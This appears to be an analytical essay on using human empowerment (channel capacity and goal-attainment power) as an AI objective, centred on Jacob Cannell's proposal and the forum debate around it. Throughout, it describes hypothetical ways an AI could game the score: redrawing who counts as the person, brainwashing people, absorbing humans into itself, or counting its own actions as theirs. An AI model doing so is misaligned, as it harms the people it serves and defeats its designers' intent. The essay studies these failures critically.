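# How an AI's empowerment objective can be met through merged systems, stand-ins and altered goals

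## What empowerment measures, and where the person enters the formula

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for AI systems. An assistant with this objective would act to leave a person able to do more: go to more places, bring about more outcomes, and reach more of the goals they might turn out to have. It could do this without knowing the person's current goal, just as a helper can unlock every door in a corridor without knowing which room somebody is heading for. The more familiar plan is to have a machine learn someone's preferences and act on them, and much of empowerment's appeal comes from the difficulty of doing that. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite work arguing that human goals shift over time, that observers cannot fully identify them, and that any prediction of them stays uncertain.

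To serve as an objective, "able to do more" has to be expressed as a number. The designers want that number to measure how much a particular human, the intended person, can do. But the formula contains only variables for actions, later states of the world and perhaps a list of goals. Someone, or some algorithm, has to decide which variables represent the intended person. If the AI can influence that decision, it may be able to raise the score without helping the person. Whether and how it can do this depends on the details of the measure.

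The empowerment measure is older than the idea of using it for assistants. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one quantity that could guide any organism or robot, whatever its body or task. They noticed that a bacterium with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher rank in its group and a person with more money in the bank all have more options.

### Influence in bits

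Their formula borrows from information theory, where a sender transmits a signal and a receiver gets something that may differ from it. Mutual information is the average amount of information, in bits, that the received signal contains about the sent one. One bit is enough to settle an even choice between two possibilities. In symbols,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about what will arrive and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what went in. The difference is the part of the variation in $Y$ that comes from $X$.

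Mutual information depends on the sender's habits as well as on the connection. Somebody who sends the same letter every time conveys no information, even over a perfect connection. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any pattern of sending could achieve, so it depends only on the connection.

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's body and surroundings as such a connection. The sent signal is a sequence of $n$ actions, and the received signal is the reading of the agent's own sensor $n$ steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

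$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Here $A$ is the action sequence, $S$ is the later sensor reading, and $p(a)$ is a probability distribution over the sequences the agent could perform. In later papers, $S$ is often the later state of the world instead.

Suppose a person stands in a hallway with four doors, and $S$ is the room they end up in. If each door opens on a different room, the room reveals which door the person took. When the four choices are equally likely, this gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information. No other probabilities give more, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. If all four doors open on the same room, the room reveals nothing about the choice, and empowerment is 0. The person can still take any door, but the choice doesn't affect where they end up. The survey chapter *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a world without chance, empowerment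 is always the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

Now suppose the fourth door opens on room 4 half the time and on room 3 the other half, so finding the person in room 3 no longer shows which door they used. We can no longer calculate empowerment by counting rooms and must find the distribution over doors that transmits the most information. (Salge and colleagues use an iterative method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, but this example is small enough to solve by hand.) The best distribution uses the first two doors with probability 4/13 each, the third with 3/13 and the fourth with 2/13. It yields $\log_2 3.25$, about 1.70 bits. Without the fourth door, empowerment would be $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits, so the faulty door adds roughly 0.12 bits, compared with 0.42 for a door that works.

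The same calculation applies over longer horizons, with sequences of moves in place of single doors. In a grid maze that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent can step in four directions or stay put, which makes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences of five moves. These lead to only 61 different squares from open floor (about 5.9 bits) and to six from the closed end of a long corridor (about 2.6 bits), so an agent that maximises empowerment will move out of the corridor. The number of sequences grows so fast with the horizon that practical systems replace the exact capacity with an estimator, a learned or simplified calculation.

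### What the maximum leaves out

For an assistant, the "max" is the most important symbol in the formula. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent with "free will", meaning one that can perform any sequence of actions, and they redraw their causal diagram so that the current state of the world doesn't influence the agent's actions. Whoever does the calculation therefore intervenes as an experimenter would, setting each action and working out what follows, without consulting any record of how the agent tends to behave.

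The distribution $p(a)$ is therefore used to score a state, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes, and not to predict what the agent will do. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) gives the example of an agent that prefers to be near a cliff because jumping is one more option, but never jumps. This design makes sense because, as *Active Inference* (2026) points out, the score would shrink if the calculation covered only the actions that someone with a fixed aim would really take. The score would be zero for a perfectly single-minded person who takes the same door every time.

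But the formula no longer includes what the person wants or what causes their choices. A door to a room they long for counts as much as a door to a broom cupboard. Three people with the same doors and rooms get the same score, even if one chooses after careful thought, another out of habit, and the third by following instructions from an earpiece. The measure is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to learn what the person wants. But because it also ignores what causes their choices, the score doesn't reflect who is really choosing.

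### A robot that looks after someone else's options

Salge and Polani applied the measure to a human as well as a robot, proposing three channel capacities in place of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself. They object that the laws rely on words like "harm", which robots do not understand and human lawyers argue about. The robot's own empowerment replaces self-preservation, since a broken robot has no empowerment. The capacity from the human's actions to the human's senses replaces protection. The capacity from the human's actions to the *robot's* senses, which they call transfer empowerment, partly replaces obedience. It is high when the robot stays within the human's influence and responds consistently, so that the human can learn to steer it.

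In the version relevant here, the robot chooses its actions to increase the person's empowerment. In one simulation, a laser blocks the person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot is right beside the person, because the robot is then an obstacle. The advantage of blocking the laser becomes pronounced only when the person is near enough to pass it. The robot's behavior comes entirely from the empowerment calculation, without any rules about lasers or personal space.

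These are proof-of-principle simulations on a flat floor, and Salge and Polani do not offer them as a complete account of how robots ought to behave. They are open about the time horizon, for one thing. A robot that looks a few steps ahead might stop a bullet or a fall, but it would object to any restriction that pays off only later, which is how a lot of human law works. (They conjecture that with a long enough horizon, human empowerment alone would produce the other two behaviours, because a person is better off over the years with a working, responsive robot.)

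Salge and Polani also note that before the robot can compute the human's empowerment, it must pick the human out of its surroundings and know which actions the human can take and how the human perceives the world. They say this is not trivial and leave it to a sufficiently reliable detection algorithm.

### Counting goals

Channel capacity measures influence of any kind, useful or not. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined creature in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes. They note that selection for empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash were useless. This is only a curiosity in a creature, but it can be a serious fault in an assistant.

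Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a robot that maximises channel capacity puts all of a person's goals out of reach. The person has three moves and four possible goals. The robot can connect the person's controls to the goals, or it can block the goals and connect the controls to a board of seven switches. With the board, each move flips one switch or none, which gives $8^3 = 512$ distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three moves, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. The robot therefore picks the board, and adding switches or moves widens the gap in capacity without limit.

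Heitzig and Potham's alternative, goal-attainment power, starts from the goals. A goal $g$ is a set of states of the world, those in which the person would have what they were after. The capability $C(s,g)$ is the discounted probability that the person, starting from state $s$, would reach $g$ if they were pursuing it. It equals 1 if $g$ already holds and 0 in a final state where $g$ does not hold. In every other state,

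$$C(s,g) = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, so that goals further off count for less. Individual power then adds up the capabilities over all the goals the person might have:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

The $h$ stands for the human; this is not the mutual information from before. The exponent $\zeta > 1$ gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals for sure has $\log_2 k$ bits. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), describes the result as an effective number of achievable goals.

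In the hallway example, if the goals are the four rooms and we ignore the discount, four good doors give 2 bits and four doors to one room give 0, as before. With the faulty fourth door and $\zeta = 2$, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is $3 + \tfrac14$ and individual power is 1.70 bits, the same as channel capacity. This match is a coincidence. If the door worked nine times in ten, individual power would be 1.93 bits and channel capacity 1.89.

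The two measures differ clearly when a person chooses between coin tosses. Suppose a person chooses which of two coins to toss, and each coin decides between two rooms of its own. Anyone who sees which room results knows which coin the person chose, so the channel capacity is 1 bit, the same as for a choice between two certain rooms. Goal-attainment power is also 1 bit for the two certain rooms, but with $\zeta = 2$ it is 0 bits for the coins, because the person can reach any given room with a probability of at most 1/2.

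These cases illustrate Heitzig and Potham's main objection to channel capacity, which is that it has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, a key aspect of power in their view. They also object that it ignores human limits. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), which is otherwise friendly to the original measure, gives an extreme example. Some fairly short string of keystrokes would give any reader control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The maximum ranges over all strings, including ones that nobody could ever find, so by that measure the money is already within the reader's power.

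Goal-attainment power avoids this by using a human behaviour model, which is the AI's prediction of what the person would do in each state, given each goal they might have. A goal that the modelled person would usually miss adds little power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot decides how many options to put on a menu, and the person tends to pick the option they want but sometimes slips. Adding options makes more goals attainable but makes each one harder to attain. Power peaks at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses; for $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the peak is at about 19 options. A robot maximising channel capacity would offer as many as it could. In another of their examples, where the person errs 10% of the time, the robot waits for one confirmation before carrying out an order.

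Those results are about small formal games, not observations of people using an assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have some evidence on how much the two measures differ in less contrived settings. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no influence was useless. They ranked the states by channel capacity and by a score that rises strictly with individual power. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So the measures overlap a good deal when nothing is set up to separate them, but not enough for an assistant to safely swap one for the other.

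Goal-attainment power also has a drawback, because it needs a list of goals and a model of the person, and somebody or something has to supply both. A guarantee about the score applies to the modelled human and, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note about their own theorem, carries over to the actual human only as far as the model is accurate.

### What someone has to settle first

Before either measure can be applied, someone must specify which part of the world counts as the person, and this involves at least four choices.

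One choice the formula leaves open is whose actions count. In the original formula, the variable $A$, the action channel, covers whatever part of the world has variations that count as the person's actions. In the goal-based version, the person's action set and behaviour model serve this purpose. The agent boundary, the line between an agent and its environment, could run at the skin, at the keyboard, or on the far side of a program that completes the person's sentences. The mathematics works equally well in each place, though the choice usually looks obvious (muscles, say, or keystrokes). Klyubin and colleagues treated the boundary as movable from the start. They observe that an agent can gain empowerment by going somewhere better or by changing its sensors and actuators, and their experiments concern the second method. An evolutionary search redesigned a simulated agent's sensor until its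 four-step empowerment at a signal source reached 4.32 bits, the most that a sensor with 20 states can carry. For an evolving organism, this is adaptation, but an AI with a person's score as its objective could use the same method to raise that score unless its designers prevent it.

Empowerment also depends on which later states count. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the page matters, but different results if the feel of the hands matters too. Klyubin and colleagues use this example to justify relying on what the agent perceives. Cannell replies that in a world made of text, a command that echoes whatever the agent types would come close to maximising the capacity from actions to observations, and that a mirror does much the same in three dimensions. Using the state of the world instead avoids the echo but counts everything, including switches.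 A compromise is to use only some components of the state, which *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) selects with a matrix that it calls a sensor. Salge and Polani warn that this selection determines which of the human's capacities the robot will protect. Heitzig and Potham make the corresponding choice when they fix the set of possible goals.

Calculating empowerment also requires someone's predictions of the later states. *Active Inference* distinguishes the control an agent could have in principle, calculated from the true dynamics, from the control it believes it has, calculated from its beliefs about those dynamics. When an AI assistant calculates a person's empowerment, there is a third set of probabilities, the AI's own, and in practice the AI will use those.

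Somebody also has to decide who is scored. Salge and Polani's simulations contain only one human, so the question doesn't arise. Heitzig and Potham's objective combines the individual scores of a set of humans, the scored population, in a way that favours the least powerful. Membership of this set is an input to the objective. Heitzig and Potham say that identifying who counts as human is likely to cause difficulties in very large settings, but they don't discuss the problem further.

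The remaining choice is what makes someone the same person later. A sequence of $n$ actions has empowerment only if the same agent takes the first action and the last, which is a large assumption over a long horizon. Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective adds up power at every future time and keeps the label $h$ on the same human throughout, whatever happens to $h$ in between. Gradual change is harder to handle than death, which brings the score to zero because a dead person can influence nothing. Cannell accepts that agents change over time and that a realistic version of the measure must therefore identify the continuity of an agent's identity. Cannell argues that any version fit for advanced AI will need a realistic model of the agent as part of the world, and that continuity of identity should follow from that model.

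## Jacob Cannell's proposal that the AI find the person in its own world model

Cannell leaves it to the AI to find the person. His essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, posted on the forum LessWrong, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. He reasons that an AGI will need a detailed model of the world whatever its goal, and that this model will include people. The designers can then apply the empowerment measure to the people in the model.

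### Power as a substitute for values

The essay starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Money, health and knowledge help someone who wants to write operas as well as someone who wants to found a bank. This is usually a problem for AI safety, because an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to gather power for itself. Cannell thinks it is also useful, because if power serves nearly every goal, an AI can serve people by giving them power, without needing a detailed model of what they value.

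The argument is meant for the long run. Any forecast of what a person will want in fifty years accumulates errors, and an AI that optimised for a slightly wrong forecast could make the error permanent. Leaving the person ready for anything avoids the forecast. In the comments under the essay, Cannell gives a formula for this. Let $V(w_t)$ be the value of the world at time $t$ by the person's own standards, $P(w_t)$ the person's power in that world, $\beta$ a discount factor, and $f$ a planner that picks the course of events with the highest total. Then

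$$\lim_{\beta \to 1} f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the distant future counts for almost as much as the present, and a planner that maximises the person's power picks nearly the same course of events as one that maximises what the person values. Cannell says existing convergence theorems imply this for a wide class of values. The result doesn't cover the short term, where somebody who buys an expensive dinner gives up options for pleasure, which is why the title includes "almost". For the near future, he would use a learned model of human wants.

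Cannell's central argument is that at least one of four statements must be true. Either instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments, or an approximate drive for empowerment is no use to an AGI, or an AGI will not learn models of itself and others, or the difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one is essentially whose empowerment it maximises. He finds the first three hard to believe, so he accepts the fourth. One commenter objected that all four could be false and that nothing in the essay rules this out. That seems right, because an AI could have good models of people and a good measure of power but still have no dependable way of applying the measure to the people its designers meant.

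### How the AI would locate other agents

In Cannell's sketch of a selfish AGI, the learned world model predicts a range of possible futures. Each predicted state contains representations of agents, including the AI. The system locates itself among them and passes its own state to the empowerment estimator, and the planner favours futures with high estimates. The altruistic AGI makes the same predictions but passes the other agents' states to the estimator instead. It still has to locate itself to tell itself apart from them.

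Cannell explained why the locating step is hard in an earlier essay, *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), where he calls it a circuit grounding problem. Programmers write the utility function, which scores outcomes, before training begins. It has to be connected to the representation of another agent, which forms during training, somewhere among billions of artificial neurons and at a time nobody can specify in advance.

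Cannell guesses that brains solved a similar problem with crude innate detectors. Each detector responds to a rough version of a concept, and the brain later learns a circuit that represents the concept well. Because the two fire together, the brain can find the learned circuit and attach the innate drive to it. Cannell calls this correlation-guided proxy matching. He notes that it can go wrong in imprinting, where a newly hatched gosling attaches itself to a nearby moving thing, which is nearly always its mother but sometimes a person. For an AI, he suggests training early agents in a simulated world, using inspection tools to find the circuits that represent other agents' interests, and installing those circuits as the detector in the next agent.

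Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, commented that he would remain very concerned about this until someone showed him the exact proxy. Byrnes points out that when one person learns that another is helpless, the thought is unpleasant, and the first person can get rid of it by helping, by avoiding thinking about the matter, or by no longer regarding the other as somebody who counts. An AI that responded in the last way would remove the helpless person from the people counted in its score, and the score would recover without anybody being helped. Cannell replied that he regards the grounding problem as fundamental and that proxy matching is his "current best vague guess" about how the brain solves it.

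### Agents that are part of the world

Cannell also discusses what he calls Cartesian objections, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The echo command and the mirror from the previous section lose most of their effect once the measure uses the predicted state of the world, because an input to one sensor changes only a small part of that state.

A more serious objection is that channel capacity treats the agent as a black box outside the world, always able to emit any string of bits. Real agents are physical, so somebody could take the agent's mind apart or unplug the wire that carries its output. A calculation that takes the output for granted would still include the influence the agent had lost. Cannell therefore wants the AI to represent the action channel as a learned prediction of physical influence, with no fixed location in memory. He also wants the model to treat future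 actions as the output of a brain or computer with limited computing power, and to count only the states that the agent might plausibly reach, so that nobody gets credit for the cryptocurrency keystrokes.

A flexible action channel would often suit a human too. If a person loses the use of their hands and starts controlling a computer by voice, a measure tied to the hands would miss the new channel. But the flexible definition doesn't clearly limit what counts as the person's channel. If it includes anything through which they influence the world, an assistant that acts on their behalf could count as part of it.

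Theorists have similar trouble with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that no event in the world can overwrite its decision rule. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's guarantees also lapse when the environment might contain a second AIXI, because such an environment falls outside the class that AIXI considers. Demski and Garrabrant go further in *Embedded Agency* (2019), saying that agents inside the world don't have well-defined input and output channels. A large enough world may even contain copies of the agent, which would destroy any such channels.

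### Does a solution for the AI carry over to the human?

Cannell doesn't think these objections matter much for safety. He argues that any powerful AI will have to overcome them for its own sake, so we can assume that a robust approximation of empowerment will be available to both selfish and altruistic systems.

Cannell argues that an AI must locate agent X in each state of a predicted future before it can compute X's empowerment over that future. The calculation therefore presupposes that X continues to exist, so in his view an altruistic AGI will preserve a human's identity much as a selfish one preserves its own.

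Some of Cannell's argument is plausible. An AI that couldn't predict the effect of being unplugged would plan badly, and developers are under pressure to fix that. The theory of embodiment is unfinished, but this is only weak evidence against him, since people manage their own bodies without one. He also has a reason to expect an AI's self-knowledge to help it model others. Most of what a mind knows about minds comes from its own case, so it will use its self-model as a template for other people until it has enough evidence to model them individually. Chess players do this when they predict an opponent's move by asking what they would play.

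But an AI has direct information about its own commands, which it doesn't have about anybody else's. *A Note on Reinforcement Learning to Develop Self-defined Agents' Behavior* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Sarah-Jayne Blakemore on how this works in people. When the brain orders a movement, it sends one signal to the regions that control the body part and another to regions that monitor the movement, which Blakemore likens to copying somebody in on an email. A robot can likewise compare what it ordered with what it sees. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) concerns a similar match, between body sense and vision. The AI gets no copy of a person's motor commands, so it has to work out from the outside which movements the person made, which ones a machine made at the person's request, and which ones the AI itself caused.

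Knowing a lot about one kind of agent may not help much with another. Byrnes remarks that he has human-level intelligence and a concept of empowerment, yet has no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He expects an AGI to learn its concept from everyday examples of people helping people, with no clear way to extend it to strange futures. Cannell replies that he isn't relying on a learned concept, because empowerment would be the system's core utility function from the start. That explains where the formula comes from, but the system would still have to get its representation of the turtle from its learned model, along with some account of what a turtle does and what would count as the same turtle later.

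This last question is hardest to answer about people, and being good at prediction doesn't answer it. Consider uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. An AI might predict every word an upload would say without having decided whether the upload is the same person who was scanned. The AI's model of itself may be a poor guide. If people routinely pause it, copy it and move it to new hardware, it might well regard all of this as ordinary survival. By the same standard, it would count a human as surviving things that many humans regard as death. Cannell expects an altruistic AGI to favour uploading and finds it plausible that it would want a smaller biological population. He also acknowledges that people disagree about whether uploading preserves identity.

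A robot that is wrong about where its own arm is will drop things, and its training can correct the error, but an AI that is wrong about which object is the person can go on scoring well, because the score is computed on the wrong object. The formula won't reveal the mistake. Cannell told one commenter that you could compute empowerment for an output channel that no agent controls, and the result would be as if an agent controlled it. The AI's early behaviour might not reveal the mistake either. Cannell says selfish and altruistic AGIs begin by doing much the same things, since both need power for themselves first. He hopes that inspection tools and simulated test worlds would expose a difference sooner.

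### Identity as a test to pass

In the comments, Charlie Steiner accepted that an AI maximising someone's empowerment could reasonably be required to keep them the same person. Steiner objected to how this requirement works in the search, where the AI looks for the future being that has the most control while still counting as the original person by whatever standard the AI uses.

Suppose the standard is a resemblance score from 0 to 1, and the AI accepts anything above 0.8. The person as they are today scores 1. If a version of them at 0.81 could hold twice as much power, the AI has a reason to produce that version and no reason to preserve the lost 0.19 of resemblance. A stricter threshold would limit the damage, but it would also rule out changes the person might choose for themselves, such as those a long education brings.

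Cannell partly agreed. He wrote that without some mechanism for preserving identity, the AI would want people to sacrifice constantly for the long term. But he denied that it would have any incentive to change their long-term goals, since empowerment serves those goals whatever they are.

Byrnes put the difficulty as a question about two schedules. In one, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and hands them to the person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday on they gather more resources for themselves. The person ends up more powerful both times, and Byrnes couldn't see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell's answer was that an AI more capable than humans would do better to create the wealth directly than to turn the person into a better earner. This may well be true, but it depends on relative costs and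 supplies no rule against brainwashing when that happens to be cheap. (Byrnes later argued, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, that a principled line between counsel and manipulation is itself very hard to draw.)

Another commenter, JenniferRM, worried that an objective like this might be just accurate enough for the AI to leave real humans "half-preserved and horrifically mutilated" while it made "parodic simulacra" of them happy. Cannell replied that if maximising power leads to the same outcomes as our own values, it can't end in mutilation unless our values do too, so any such outcome would be a "failure in recognizing future self". He called this a real issue, but one that arises for any implementation, regardless of its utility function.

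He is right that an AI with learned human values would also need to know whose values to serve. But the reply restricts what the formula can be used for. $P$ has to be the power of the same individuals whose values are in $V$, and the limit doesn't guarantee that. Cannell acknowledges elsewhere in the thread that making sure the two functions identify the same agents "seems like much of the challenge".

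### Which Bob, and how many people

The same choice arises in an exchange about whether people always want to be as empowered as possible. Stephen Zhao pointed out that they don't. Tourists board submarines and protesters have themselves tied to trees, accepting fewer options for the sake of something they have decided to do. JenniferRM had raised the extreme case of a person who wants to die after centuries of a full life.

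Cannell's response was that a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, and he illustrated it with Bob, a happy man until a cosmic ray causes a benign brain tumour that makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would have wanted protection from this, and Cannell holds that his wish to live outweighs the later Bob's wish to die. Few people would object in the case of a tumour. But Cannell generalises the argument to all possible versions of Bob, most of whom want to live, and then to other people, on the grounds that the boundary between versions of ourselves and versions of others is "soft and illusive". By this point the actual Bob is one voice among a great many hypothetical ones. JenniferRM's person isn't ill or mistaken in any obvious way, and it is unclear why the wishes of those other versions should settle the matter. (Zhao also observed that euthanasia is legal in several countries.)

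Cannell also treats the boundaries between agents that exist at the same time as flexible. He notes that the two halves of a brain usually coordinate so well that they form one agent, although surgery that separates them can reveal two. He then imagines two agents with identical goals and a shared world model. They have different action channels and therefore different empowerment scores, but as a group they can achieve more for both, and the difference between them becomes something like the difference between two hemispheres. He wonders whether computing empowerment for "a single coordinated mega-agent" would work for humanity as a whole, but isn't sure. In the same comment, he suggests that the true agents may be software minds spread across several brains rather than the brains themselves, as when a reader's brain partly simulates the writer.

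This is a defensible description of agency, but it is risky as part of an objective, because the reasoning about hemispheres would apply just as well to a person and an AI. Cannell recognised the danger in replies he added to Byrnes's post *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022). He wrote that any successful scheme needs a conservative model of the humanity it is to empower, one that prevents the AI from changing humans too much. Otherwise the AI "just assimilates us into itself", and empowering itself becomes equivalent to empowering us.

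This qualification is large because an AI that builds a self-model for its own use would have no reason to make it conservative about humans, so somebody has to supply the conservative model separately. The qualification is also in tension with the original essay, where Cannell asks whether the AI would empower animals, dead people, fictional beings or the earth. He answers "maybe yes", depending on how widely it recognises agency, and suggests that wider conceptions are probably more robust in the long term. The two positions are compatible if the AI recognises many kinds of agents and strictly limits how much each may change. However, Cannell doesn't explain in the essay how to build a recogniser with both properties.

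Identifying the person correctly wouldn't be enough either. One commenter imagined an AI that forces a human to sit in front of a box, encrypts whatever the human does, and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different universe, so the channel capacity is enormous, but the human doesn't know which action leads where. Cannell's demand for realism about how people think would help here if the measure counted only outcomes the person could deliberately bring about.

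In the essay, Cannell suggests defining agents as systems that maintain a high capacity to influence the future, and concludes that agency is "relatively easy to recognize". An empowerment objective that used this definition would identify agents by the same property the AI is trying to increase. The AI could then raise its score by building new things with a lot of influence, since they would count as agents too.

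Others on the forum thought recognition was much harder. In February 2024, someone proposed that AI should optimise for the agency of other beings, and another user replied that Cannell's essay already contained a version of the idea. This user asked how anyone could specify the goal precisely enough that the AI would protect the beings they had in mind, and said that identifying the agents in a piece of matter was still unsolved. They hoped for further progress from the research behind *Discovering Agents*, which gives a formal method for finding agents in causal models, and worried that an AI might otherwise produce an imitation of agency, such as pictures of it. The discussion also covered possible cartels, in which two or more agents raise each other's agency scores, as artificial agents in training sometimes do when they find they can earn easy points from one another.

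## Counting the AI's actions as the person's

Cannell warned that an AI with too loose a model of humanity might absorb people into itself and treat its own power as theirs. Channel capacity would reward an AI for doing this, because a person's own score has a ceiling. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S) \le H(A).$$

The later state of the world can't contain more information about a person's actions than the actions themselves contained. For a person who acts $T$ times and has $|\mathcal{A}_h|$ options each time, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an upper limit on empowerment of $T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}_h|$ bits. Somebody who can only answer one yes-or-no question every ten seconds therefore has at most 6 bits of empowerment over a minute, however powerful the machine that carries out the answers.

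A helpful AI can bring a person's empowerment up to its ceiling by making the world respond to what they do. It can also raise the ceiling by giving them better controls. For example, replacing a two-way switch with a four-way one doubles the ceiling. But if the calculation counts the AI's outputs among the person's actions, the ceiling depends on how much the AI can output, and the person's slowness no longer limits the score. The calculation then treats the person and the AI as a composite agent, a single agent with one set of actions. The AI can raise the composite agent's score by getting more motors, accounts and network connections for itself.

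Designers could have an innocent reason for drawing the boundary this way. Channel capacity depends on how many outcomes a person can choose between, not on how large or difficult they are. Someone who can have a bridge built by saying yes has 1 bit, the same as someone with a light switch. An assistant that does a lot of good work from a short instruction therefore gets little credit, and counting some of that work as the person's might look like a fair correction.

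### Ten presses of a switch

Suppose a person presses a switch ten times, left or right each time. An AI observes the presses and then sets a machine to one of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ outcomes, one for each possible pattern of presses. If the AI obeys by setting the matching outcome, the person can bring about any of the outcomes and has $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits of influence. If the AI ignores the presses, the person has 0 bits.

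The composite's actions are the presses and the AI's settings together. The maximum in the capacity formula lets all of these vary freely, and the AI's settings alone can produce every outcome. The composite therefore scores 10 bits whether or not the AI obeys, because the calculation leaves out how the AI actually responds to the person. If the machine had $2^{20}$ outcomes, the composite would score 20 bits, while the person could still have at most 10.

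To tell the obedient AI from the one that ignores the person, we can vary only the presses and hold the AI's policy fixed. (A policy is the rule that determines what the AI does in each situation.) Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build this into their version of the measure. If $s$ is the current state, $a_h$ the human's action and $a_r$ the robot's, the channel they score is

$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r),$$

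where $\pi_r$ is the robot's policy. The sum averages over what the robot would do, which makes the robot part of the person's environment. In the switch example, the state includes the earlier presses by the time the AI acts. An obedient policy turns 1,024 patterns of presses into 1,024 outcomes, and a policy that ignores the presses gives the same result for all of them.

The policy has to stay fixed while the AI's setting remains free to change. If an experimenter froze the setting too, even the obedient AI would leave the person with 0 bits of empowerment, because it could no longer respond to them.

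The same calculation works for cases in between:

| What the AI does | Person's score (bits) | Composite's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys all ten presses | 10 | 10 |
| Obeys half the time, otherwise picks an outcome at random | 4.0 | 10 |
| Obeys the first three presses and decides the rest at random | 3 | 10 |
| Ignores the presses and picks an outcome at random | 0 | 10 |

Information theory has a rule for dividing up the composite's total:

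$$I(A_h, A_r; S) = I(A_h; S) + I(A_r; S \mid A_h).$$

The first term is the person's contribution, and the second is what the AI's setting adds for someone who already knows the presses. If every pattern of presses is equally likely, the four rows of the table divide the total as 10 + 0, 4 + 6, 3 + 7 and 0 + 10. An AI that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer the first division to the last. An AI that maximised only the first term would do best by obeying. The problem in this example therefore comes entirely from counting the AI's actions as the person's.

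Goal-attainment power has the same weakness. If each outcome counts as a possible goal and the discount is ignored, the person can reach all 1,024 goals with the obedient AI and has 10 bits, but can reach only one goal with an AI that always sets the same outcome and has 0 bits. This is correct as long as the AI responds only to the presses. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the measure, the calculation varies the person's hypothetical goal but keeps the robot's policy fixed. This protection would fail if the human behaviour model came to describe the person and the AI together. The modelled "person" would then set the machine directly, and every goal would look attainable even if the AI ignored the switch.

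### Ways the AI's actions could come to count

An AI could become part of the composite through quite ordinary engineering. The simplest way is through an interface that rewrites commands. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, study interfaces for people who can't act on a machine directly, such as somebody whose prosthetic limb reads electrical signals from their muscles. In one of their experiments, a user plays a lunar landing game with hand gestures in front of a webcam. The user gives a command $x_t$, the interface turns it into an action $a_t$, and the world moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$. Their score for an interface is

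$$I(x_t; (s_t, s_{t+1})) = I(s_t; x_t) + I(x_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t).$$

The first term is high when the user's commands vary but depend predictably on the situation, which Reddy and colleagues take as a sign that the interface is intuitive. The second term is the user's influence on what happens next, which would fall to zero if the interface ignored the user. The interface's own action $a_t$ doesn't appear in either term.

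But if a designer replaced $x_t$ with $a_t$, everything the interface did would count as the user's action. This could easily happen by accident, because a robot arm's log records the commands that reached the motors, which are the interface's actions. Similarly, when someone types a few words and writing software supplies the rest of the message, a score based on the finished text counts the whole message as theirs, although their position is closer to the third row of the table.

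The interface's help can add to a person's empowerment score even if the interface isn't counted as part of the person. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* treats the robot as part of the environment and describes two ways a human can influence what it senses. The human can change the surroundings directly, or the robot can notice what the human did and respond. Salge and Polani write that a robot that responds consistently extends the human's empowerment, because its actions amplify the human's.

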